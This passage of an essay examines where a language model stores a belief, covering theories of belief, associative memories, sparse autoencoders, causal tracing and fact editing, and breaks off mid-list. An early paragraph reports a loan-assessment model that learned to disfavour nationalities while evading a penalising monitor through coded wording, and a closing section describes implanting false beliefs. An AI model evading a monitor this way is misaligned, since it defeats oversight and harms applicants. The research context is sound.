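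A thought log wouldn't have to record where any of these attitudes are. Chalmers describes an extension called "mechanism logging", which would record the mechanisms responsible for an attitude whenever possible. The program that brings its queen out early shows why this might not always be possible. A log of stored representations would leave out "I should get my queen out early". A log designed to help an opponent predict the program would include it, but the entry for its mechanism would have to list a general scoring rule, the rules of chess and the lack of any rule to protect the queen.

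Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to the problem through work on detecting deception. To test a detector, they need examples in which they know a model was trying to make someone believe something false. They adopt a version of Dennett's view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. They think an explicit representation may be enough for belief but isn't necessary.

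One of their examples is a model that another group of researchers trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may simply have acquired a habit of writing about some nationalities that way, in which case there was no belief about the monitor to find.

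Normally we can work out what an agent believes if we know what it wants and see what it does. We know roughly what animals want, such as food, safety and mates, but it is unclear what language models want, if anything. Smith and colleagues therefore say that attributing attitudes to models is "very underdetermined". Asking a model doesn't solve the problem, because in an ordinary conversation all it does is write text, so we can't easily check its words against its actions. We can do this with a person who says that the ice is safe but refuses to walk on it.

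Smith and colleagues also suggest that there may sometimes be no "ground truth" about which belief an agent has. In their example, a man arrives at his office and says that he left his keycard at home. Many propositions could describe his belief, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in the bedroom, or in his coat pocket, and there may be no fact about exactly which one he believes. This applies to people as much as to AI systems. They don't conclude that beliefs are meaningless or impossible to tell apart.

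This kind of indeterminacy is mostly harmless for the belief about the Eiffel Tower. There may be no fact about whether the model's belief concerns the city of Paris proper or the wider urban area, but it clearly doesn't concern Rome. Deception is more difficult because the competing descriptions differ in ways that matter. If nothing in the model's behaviour or workings settled whether it wanted to mislead the monitor, no search could locate that desire. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful. They think strategic deception is identifiable in principle, and that models taking actions in complex settings may provide clearer examples.

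The table below gives each theory's answers for the Eiffel Tower belief and for honesty.

| Theory | Where is the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris? | Where is the value of honesty? | What could leave the question without a single answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | Where the stored representation is, provided that it does a belief's job | Where a stored goal or rule of honesty is, if there is one | The system derives the belief without storing it, or the representation shares its parts with others |
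| Functionalism (Armstrong, Lewis) | Where the realizer is | Where the realizer is | Nothing plays the whole role, or several things do |
| Functionalism (Putnam) | It is a state of the whole model; its realizer may have a place inside | The same | The realizer may not be a single thing |
| Dispositionalism | It belongs to the whole model; only its causal basis has a place inside | The same, with a wider range of behaviour | Different dispositions have different causal bases |
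| Interpretationism | Nowhere in particular inside; it is part of the best interpretation of the whole system | The same | Several interpretations fit equally well |

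## How one set of weights can hold many facts

A representationalist looks for a stored item that carries the belief about the Eiffel Tower, and a functionalist looks for whatever plays the belief's role. Networks use the same weights for many facts at once, which makes both searches harder than they would be if each fact had its own weights. A memory with only four weights is enough to show how this sharing works and how it affects the question of where one fact is.

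### A memory with four weights

A linear associative memory is a matrix, or grid of numbers, that turns one vector into another. The vector that goes in is the key and the vector that comes out is the value. To store a fact, we multiply every entry of its value by every entry of its key, which gives a grid of products, and add that grid to the matrix. For facts with keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$,

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\mathsf T},$$

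and to look up a fact we multiply $W$ by its key.

Let the key $k_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ stand for the Eiffel Tower and the value $v_1 = (1, 2)$ for Paris. Let $k_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$ stand for the Colosseum and $v_2 = (2, 1)$ for Rome. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & -1.2 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & -0.4 \\ 2.0 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

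Both lookups give the right value:

$$W k_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.32 - 0.32 \\ 1.2 + 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W k_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.76 + 0.24 \\ 1.6 - 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This works because each key has length one and the two are perpendicular, so $k_1 \cdot k_2 = 0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. When the input is the Eiffel Tower key, the Colosseum fact contributes $v_2 (k_2 \cdot k_1)$, which is zero.

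Every entry of $W$ combines both facts. The 2.2 in the top left corner is the sum of 0.6 from the Eiffel Tower and 1.6 from the Colosseum, and if we set it to zero, both lookups go wrong. But if we subtract the whole Eiffel Tower grid from $W$, the Eiffel Tower key returns $(0, 0)$ and the Colosseum key still returns $(2, 1)$. So we can remove one fact without affecting the other, even though each is spread over every weight in the memory. Rank-one editing, which the next section describes, adds a grid of this kind to a language model's weights.

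The same $W$ also turns the key $(1, 0)$ into its first column, $(2.2, 2.0)$, and the key $(0, 1)$ into its second column, $(-0.4, 1.0)$. Someone who set out to store those two pairs, instead of the facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, would have ended up with the same four numbers. The matrix alone therefore doesn't show which pairs are the stored ones. That depends on which keys the rest of the network sends to $W$ and how it uses the resulting values. If the earlier layers turn "Eiffel Tower" into $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the later ones turn $(1, 2)$ into "Paris", then $W$ stores the Eiffel Tower fact. In a network with different layers around it, the same $W$ could store different facts.

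What counts as removing one fact also depends on the description. Deleting the pair with the key $(1, 0)$ means setting the left column to zero. This removes only that pair under one description, but it damages both facts under the other, where the Eiffel Tower key then returns $(-0.32, 0.8)$ and the Colosseum key returns $(0.24, -0.6)$.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show that a computation can have this feature even without matrices. Suppose a circuit has four switches. One part checks whether switches 1 and 2 match, another checks whether 3 and 4 match, and the output shows whether the two results agree. We can also describe the circuit as having one part that checks switches 1 and 2 and another that computes the final result from all four switches, which the output then copies. We can calculate the values in either description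 from those in the other. But changing the result of the check on switches 1 and 2 changes the output under the first description and not under the second, because the two descriptions hold different things fixed. Geiger and colleagues say that how we divide a system into variables depends on which operations on it we treat as basic.

### Dogs have fur

The best-known argument that networks like these have no beliefs is in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Connectionism is the approach of modeling the mind with neural networks, and eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires do not exist.

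In the common-sense view, they say, beliefs are separate items that have meanings and cause things. A person can lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. One belief can also affect a person's reasoning while another plays no part. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would let him conclude that the butler is lying, and the common-sense view assumes that there is normally a fact about which one he used.

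Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, Network A, to classify sixteen propositions, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Cats have gills"). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as sixteen ones and zeros, half for the animal and half for the feature attributed to it, and trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training set.

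Each of these answers draws on many weights, and most of those weights also help produce answers about other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition helped to produce an answer. They also trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of B was the added belief. They argue that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but they do not claim that it does.

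The widespread differences between Network B's weights and those of the original network don't show that the seventeenth proposition has no component of its own. Two training runs that start from different random weights will usually end with different weights even when they learn exactly the same things. Adding the Colosseum to the four-weight memory also changes every number, but what we added is still one definite grid. Ramsey and colleagues saw that something like this might be possible. They mention a computer that scatters the parts of a sentence across its memory and can still erase that sentence alone, and they concede that finding a hidden scheme of this kind in their networks would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that one was likely.

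For Network A itself they seem to be right, and the codes they chose show why. The code for "fur" is 00001111, "fins" is 00001100, "fleas" is 00111111 and "legs" is 00111100. Digit by digit, fur equals fins plus fleas minus legs. It follows that

$$x_{\text{dogs have fur}} = x_{\text{dogs have fins}} + x_{\text{dogs have fleas}} - x_{\text{dogs have legs}},$$

where each $x$ is the full string of sixteen digits. Suppose we change the weights between the input and the hidden units in a way that leaves the hidden units' totals for the three propositions on the right exactly as they were. The totals for "Dogs have fur" can't change either. So nothing in those 64 weights belongs to that proposition alone, and the few weights and biases that remain serve all sixteen propositions. But this comes from how the experimenters coded the animals and their parts, so it tells us nothing about networks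 in general. A language model develops its own keys during training, with thousands of entries each, and they may be much easier to tell apart.

### Which belief did Clouseau use?

Andy Clark replied that we can tell which belief caused an action without finding a separate part for each belief. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* gives Clark's example of a man who sees a car crash and dials 999. The man wouldn't have dialled if he hadn't believed there was a crash, but he would have dialled even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. So his belief about the crash caused the call, however his brain stores the two beliefs.

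Stich objects that Clark's test fails when someone could have reached the same conclusion another way. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion from the belief about the train. Without that belief, he might still have reached it by remembering that the hotel was closed. The test would then give the wrong result about whether he used the belief about the train.

In a linear memory, we can tell which of two stored facts produced an answer, even if either could have produced it. Suppose the memory $W$ stores two facts with perpendicular keys, one for the train and one for the hotel, and both have the value "the butler is lying". If the rest of the network sends the train key, the hotel fact contributes exactly zero, even though the network might have sent the hotel key next if the train key had returned nothing. The train fact therefore produced the answer, although every weight was involved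 in computing it. We can see this from the terms of the sum that $W$ computed, without asking what would have happened otherwise.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a concrete network as a counterexample to the argument of Ramsey and colleagues. They say the argument assumes that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes their example as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

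One might object that whatever is separate in such a network isn't really distributed, and that whatever is distributed isn't really separate. There is something to this. If we measure inputs along $k_1$ and $k_2$ instead of along the original axes, the four-weight memory becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with Paris in the left column and Rome in the right. Each fact now has two weights to itself. But that makes "distributed" a matter of which axes we use. The objection therefore can't show that the facts lack separate locations. It shows that to find them we may have to look along directions that no single unit picks out.

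People often confuse distributed storage, in which one fact is spread over many weights, with superpositional storage, in which the same weights serve many facts. The scattered sentence in the computer's memory is distributed but not superpositional, because no other sentence shares its bytes. Haybron (2000) argues that any problem with explaining what a network does by citing one of its stored facts comes from superposition, not distribution. The four-weight memory suggests that even superposition causes no problem as long as the keys are far enough apart.

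Ramsey and colleagues also argued that many different networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and that these networks have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. In common-sense psychology, by contrast, the people who believe that dogs have fur form a real kind, about which we can generalise. Paul Smolensky defended belief against this argument in *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology* (1991). Networks with no hidden units show how believers could have a property in common. Such a network accepts a proposition with the code $x$ whenever $w \cdot x$ is above some threshold, where $w$ is its list of weights. All the networks that accept "Dogs have fur" then have weights on the same side of one boundary, however much they differ otherwise. This shared property doesn't give the belief a place inside any of the networks, because which side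 of the boundary a network is on depends on all of its weights together.

Egan thinks the argument goes wrong at an earlier step. Ramsey and colleagues infer that because no separate part of the network represents a proposition, its representation causes nothing. This follows only if distributed things can't be causes. She compares beliefs with genes. A gene can be a single unit with a definite effect in genetics, even though the chemicals that make it up don't form a natural unit in biochemistry. Her example, the gene for sickle cell disease, is not ideal, since biochemists can say exactly which change in the DNA is responsible, but the general point still holds. A belief may be one thing in psychology and a scattered collection of weights in a description of the network. In that case, the belief is real but has no tidy location.

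In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark goes further, saying that the inner facts that correspond to a belief are not localised, and that perhaps only whole organisms in their surroundings can carry such contents. Like the dispositionalists, he keeps beliefs by giving up the idea that they have a location inside the system.

Stich himself came to doubt that the dispute had an answer. When a theory turns out to be badly wrong, we sometimes say that the things it described never existed, as with phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought escaped from burning things. Sometimes we say that they existed but people were wrong about them, as with Ptolemy's planets. Stich no longer thought that any correct theory of reference decides between these verdicts in hard cases, and he concluded that "there are no beliefs" is very likely neither true nor false. If he is right, a complete map of a language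 model's weights would show how the model comes to answer "Paris" but might not settle whether we had mapped beliefs.

### More features than dimensions

The four-weight memory is full. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, and any further key must overlap with the others. Suppose we add a third fact, that the Brandenburg Gate is in Berlin, with the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(1, -1)$. The new key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower key by 0.6, so looking up the Eiffel Tower now gives

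$$(1, 2) + 0.6 \times (1, -1) = (1.6, 1.4),$$

which is closer to Rome's $(2, 1)$ than to Paris's $(1, 2)$. This is interference. Learning where the Brandenburg Gate is has moved the Eiffel Tower.

Activations have the same problem. A layer may need to represent far more features than its vectors have entries, which is possible if the features' directions are not quite perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions point 120 degrees apart, at $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. When one feature is present with strength 1, it scores 1 and the others score $-0.5$, so a rule that treats negative scores as zero recovers all three strengths correctly. When two are present, each scores only 0.5. When all three are present, their vectors cancel and every score is 0.

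Features interfere much less in larger spaces. Two directions chosen at random in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 when $d$ is 4,096. If a hundred other features are present at equal strength, their overlaps partly cancel and together change a feature's score by about $10/64$, or 0.16, while the feature itself contributes 1. If 4,096 others were present, the disturbance would be as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works well for features that are absent from most texts, which is true of the Eiffel Tower and nearly everything else a language model knows about.

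### What sparse autoencoders recover

If a network packs its features together like this, reading off single units won't reveal them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that researchers train to unpack them. It takes an activation vector $h$ from the model and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ has one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary, usually many more entries than $h$ has, and $\sigma$ makes most of them zero and the rest positive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The SAE multiplies the direction of each active feature by its entry in $z$ and adds up the results to get $\hat h$, which training makes as close as possible to $h$. In one common version, TopK, the SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries, for example 64 out of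 16,384. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Paris" or "famous buildings".

An SAE trained on activations describes what passes through the weights. Even a perfect SAE would find the equivalent of keys and values, such as the directions for "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris", but it would not show how the weights connect them.

It is also unclear whether the directions an SAE finds are the model's own. An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, so researchers can train it again with another seed and compare the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* for a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than an older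 type did. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to break up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and estimated for each feature the probability that a new run would contain a similar one. The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it, because many turned up in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none. We can't compare the 0.75 directly with the 30 per cent, because they come from different models and dictionary sizes.

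The stable features also matter more. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them, GPT-2's predictions got much worse than when they removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less than half as often and tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. A feature for a city that appears in many texts would probably be stable.

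"Similar" is a loose standard here, though. Two features counted as the same if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7, which allows them to point about 45 degrees apart. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, that is far too close to be a coincidence, but the features can still differ. The keys $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.8, so they would match, yet in the four-weight memory one returns $(1, 2)$ and the other $(-0.4, 1.0)$.

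The unstable features from one run, taken together, covered much the same region of the activation space as those from another, so they were not noise either. The two pairs of keys for $W$ show how this can happen. The vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ lie in the same plane as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and we can build any point in the plane from either pair. If a model uses a plane without favouring any directions in it, one training run may settle on one pair and the next run on another. In such a case we can identify the plane, but there may be no fact about which directions in it the model uses.

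Gerasimov and colleagues also review other work from 2025 and 2026 that gives evidence against a single correct dictionary. Leask and colleagues found that features change with the size of the dictionary. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers whose weights were still random, and automatic methods still produced plausible descriptions of the features. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a sensible label for a feature is poor evidence that the model learned the corresponding concept.

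Some of the instability can be reduced. Cho and colleagues report that SAEs agree more across seeds when they are trained on text generated by the model itself. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, built new SAEs from those that recurred most often, and found that the new SAEs reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as ordinary ones. But selecting features because they recur is bound to make dictionaries agree. Finding out whether GPT-2's later layers respond to those particular directions requires changing the activations along them and seeing what the model does.

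## Tracing and editing a stored fact

To find out which activations a network uses, researchers have to change some of them and see what happens to the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this for facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which opens with the question "Where does a large language model store its facts?" They combined causal tracing, a search for activations that bring back a lost answer, with a method for rewriting a single fact in the weights. Later experiments have cast doubt on whether the two methods point to the same place, and on whether either one shows where the network stores the fact.

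### Losing Seattle and getting it back

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates causal tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The Space Needle is a tower in Seattle, and the model is GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 28 layers. The method needs three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher records the activations.
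2. In the noised run, the researcher adds random numbers to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they reach the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In a restored run, the noise stays, but at one token position $t$ and one layer $\ell$ the researcher puts back the activation $v_{t,\ell}$ from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

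The tracing effect is the amount by which this raises the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{effect}(t,\ell) = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised subject, } v_{t,\ell} \text{ restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised subject}).$$

For example, if restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.462, its effect would be 0.461, half of the 0.922 that the noise took away. Repeating the third step for every position and layer maps where restoring activations helps most.

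The map is less precise than it looks, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. Hase and colleagues restore five in most of their experiments, so a high score for layer 16 describes layers 14 to 18 together.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the activation at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Activations just before the output also mattered, as expected, but the effect at the subject's name was a surprise. It came mainly from the feed-forward blocks. Restoring their contributions there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6.

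From this they proposed that, as the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recognise the subject and add what the model has learned about it to the running sum. Attention in later layers would then carry the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting the fact

Tracing concerns activations, so Meng and colleagues needed another method to test whether the weights of those feed-forward blocks store the facts. They called it Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix in a feed-forward block as an associative memory, like the one with four weights in the previous section.

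To make a model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the researcher first needs a key. ROME takes the numbers that enter the matrix at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and averages them over a set of short random texts ending in that name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when the block outputs it, while leaving the model's predictions for "Eiffel Tower is a" much as they were. Finally it changes the matrix so that the key $k_*$ returns the new value:

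$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits how much the edit disturbs other memories. The change is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

In the four-weight memory the keys are perpendicular and have length one, so $C$ drops out. The Eiffel Tower key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, it currently returns Paris, $(1, 2)$, and we want Rome, $(2, 1)$. The difference is $(1, -1)$, so

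$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & -0.4 \\ 2.0 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.8 & 0.4 \\ 1.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All four weights have changed. The Eiffel Tower key now returns $(2, 1)$, and the Colosseum key still does too.

ROME worked well by the standards of 2022. On a test set of 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one almost every time, and did so for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. It still gave the correct answer the higher probability for 75.4 per cent of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary training on the new fact reduced that figure to 40.4 per cent. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts. Newer editors such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit use the same general approach.

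However, the formula works even if the matrix previously returned nothing for the key. The search for $v_*$ also holds the rest of the network fixed, so it will find a value strong enough to outweigh the other layers' contributions. ROME can therefore write a fact into a layer that never held it.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit from traces averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues individually traced 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. Many of the traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and MEMIT edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If a fact is stored where its trace peaks, an edit should work best there.

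The tracing effect did not predict how well an edit worked. For each fact, the researchers edited nine layers with ROME and measured how far each edit raised the probability of a false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

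The 94.7 per cent is less informative than it sounds. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so most of that figure must come from the difference between the last layer and the rest. Because nearly every edit succeeded, there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But tracing never added more than 3.2 points, even when Hase and colleagues scored edits by rephrased prompts or by prompts about similar subjects, or when they used other editing methods, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL.

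They also tried erasing or strengthening a fact instead of inserting a false one, but tracing was no better a guide to where to edit. Tracing results and editing success were most clearly related in a variant they call Fact Forcing, where the researcher adds noise to the subject, as in tracing, and then edits the weights until the model gives the *correct* answer despite the noise. With ordinary training methods, tracing then explained about 3 per cent more of the variation in editing success, which is too much to be chance but of little practical use. Even here, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

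Editing can work at layers where, according to the trace, the fact isn't stored. Hase and colleagues suggest this is because a model builds up information about the subject over many layers, and an edit to one layer can override what the others have added. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because other research shows that reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters. Meng and colleagues had cited a different study, in which reordering the layers made little difference, and had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

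### The same fact in other words

Tracing the same fact can point to different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for exploring tracing and editing, and uses it to trace several phrasings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. The trace for "Paris" pointed to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, the layer changed from 18 to 14 when "The Space Needle is located in downtown" was reworded as "You can find the Space Needle in downtown".

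These few examples are not a survey, and Benz and colleagues say that the results tended to fall in the same region of the network. But if "the belief is in layer 16" is a claim about the belief rather than about one sentence, rewording the sentence shouldn't change the layer.

The prompt's wording can also supply part of the answer. In both Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the model's ten leading candidates by layer 3, long before the layer that tracing identified. Benz and colleagues think the word "downtown" caused this. When they moved it to the start of the sentence, away from the blank, "Seattle" no longer appeared among the early candidates.

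Searches for smaller parts run into the same difficulty. In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that a model recalls a fact through a few "knowledge neurons", individual units in its feed-forward blocks. They looked for the units whose activity most influenced the right answer, and reported that two to five were enough to locate a fact. In *Knowledge Localization* (2024), Chen, Cao and colleagues checked whether different phrasings of a fact lead to the same units. For each fact, they collected the units found for any phrasing and calculated what share were found for more than one phrasing.

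This share fell below the threshold with all three search methods for 77 per cent of the facts in LLaMA3-8b, 55 per cent in LLaMA2-7b and 42 per cent in GPT-2. For those facts in LLaMA3-8b, it averaged about 3 per cent. The threshold is a matter of choice, but even the facts that passed it in LLaMA3-8b shared only 16 to 19 per cent of their units on average.

Chen and colleagues then tried erasing facts by setting the weights of these units to zero. When they erased the units for one phrasing of an inconsistent fact in LLaMA3-8b, the score for erasing the answer was 0.34 for that phrasing but only 0.04 for others. Erasing the units for every phrasing raised the score for other phrasings to 0.40, but it also cut the score for leaving unrelated facts alone from 0.90 to 0.50 and made the model about twice as bad at predicting ordinary text, by the usual measure. Chen and colleagues conclude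 that for many facts the units depend on the question rather than the fact, and that attention selects the units used to answer a given question.

Some facts seem to be stored in more than one place. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work that found "degenerate" knowledge neurons, separate groups of units that can each express the same fact on their own. A functionalist would then have several candidates for the belief. The paper also recommends searching for a fact with several questions in several languages, since a single question may give an inaccurate location.

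Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar. In BERT, an older language model, they found one unit for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", in the same layers as the units for facts. They take this as evidence against the idea that such units store knowledge, but by itself it isn't, because a network could keep its facts and its grammar in the same place. Their other results are stronger evidence against the idea. Switching off the unit for plurals also made the model less likely to write "scattered", which isn't a plural word but often comes before one. Switching off such units shifted the probabilities but changed the model's choice of word in at most 5.2 per cent of cases, so the rest of the network usually determines the choice.

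### Success at random places

Researchers often argue that if editing part of a network changes a behaviour in the expected way, the behaviour must come from that part. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this argument on truthful answers to questions that people often get wrong, which is a broader behaviour than recalling a single fact. Earlier work had picked out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention layers) in a 7-billion-weight model as the place to intervene. Adding a suitable vector to the output of those 16 heads made the model more truthful, while adding vectors to 16 random heads had much less effect.

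The comparison favoured the 16 heads, because the vectors came from the same measurements used to choose those heads. Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads. The best edit at the chosen 16 made the model about as truthful as training across all the heads did, but the best edit at a random 16 was often just as good. When they tried 24 single heads picked at random, five worked as well as the full training, though one could not easily read from any of those five whether an answer was true.

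Five heads can't each be the one place where the model's truthfulness is. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is, by itself, little or no evidence of location. They allow that "location" might usefully mean something stronger than "an edit here can change the behaviour" but weaker than "only an edit here can change it". They see no use for a definition that a random place meets equally well.

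Their result concerns truthfulness, and editing random heads might work less well for a fact about the Eiffel Tower. Still, there is reason to expect the problem with any edit found by training, because the edit contains information from the training examples. A successful edit shows what someone can write at that place, which may not be what was there before.

### Three questions about one fact

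Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: where information passes on its way to the answer, where a change is enough to alter the answer, and where the network stores the fact. These locations can differ even in a three-layer network.

Suppose the network's answer depends on a sum in which $(1, 2)$ means Paris and $(2, 1)$ means Rome. Layer 1 recognises the Eiffel Tower and writes the code 7. Layer 2 turns the code 7 into $(1, 2)$, whichever landmark produced it. Layer 3 adds $(0, 0)$, and the network answers "Paris".

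If we noise the subject and then restore the output of layer 2, "Paris" comes back, because the information passes through there. The same would happen with the Louvre or any other landmark in Paris, so nothing in layer 2 is specific to the tower. If we want the answer "Rome", we can leave layers 1 and 2 alone and make layer 3 add $(1, -1)$ whenever the subject is the Eiffel Tower, since

$$(1, 2) + (1, -1) = (2, 1).$$

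So a change at layer 3 is enough. But only layer 1 connects this tower with this city, although the code 7 means Paris only because of what layer 2 does with it.

Tracing can help find where information passes through a network, and ROME can help find where a change is enough to alter the answer. Hase and colleagues similarly say that tracing and editing address different questions, and that a poor match between their results doesn't make either wrong. Neither method directly tests where the network stores the fact. Erasing weights comes closer, but a part can be necessary for an answer without holding the fact. For example, the small network would fail on every landmark in Paris without layer 2.

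The example also shows how an edit can leave the network inconsistent. After we change layer 3, layer 1 still writes 7 for the Eiffel Tower. If another part of the network uses that code to plan trips, it will still send visitors to Paris.

### A new belief or a new answer?

Edits to real models can fail to carry over to related prompts. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer". When they changed "toothache" to "tooth pain", the edited model's answer was a dentist. After another edit, the model gave Rome as the capital of Canada, but it completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government".

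The Ottawa case is harder to judge than the dentist case. Meng and colleagues had already reported that ROME's edits work in only one direction. In their view, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. If the model's original facts are also one-directional, an edit that doesn't carry over to the reversed sentence may still have completely changed the fact in the direction it targeted. It would then be hard to say whether the model had one belief about the Space Needle or two.

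Another test is whether an edit carries over to conclusions that follow from the new fact. Niu and colleagues give an example from Yao and colleagues, who edited a model so that the engineer Watts Humphrey had attended Harvard instead of Trinity College. The model should then give Boston instead of Dublin as the city where he studied. Edits carried over to such conclusions about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for simple rephrasings.

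Benz and colleagues converted the running sum at each layer of GPT-2 XL into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last. When the unedited model completed "Elon Musk was born in", a word connected with South Africa first ranked among the top ten candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to "Germany", that word already ranked first at layer 24. Benz and colleagues argue that if the edit had updated the model's knowledge, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. Tracing would have selected layer 7 for this edit, and editing there gave similar results.

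Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more systematically how deeply a model believes a fact that researchers have implanted. They chose 24 false facts in four groups, from claims about events after the model's training data ended to plain absurdities such as "gravity follows an inverse cube law". For each one they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, and used it to implant the fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

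- telling the model in its instructions, with the most convincing of 20 prompts;
- editing the weights with AlphaEdit;
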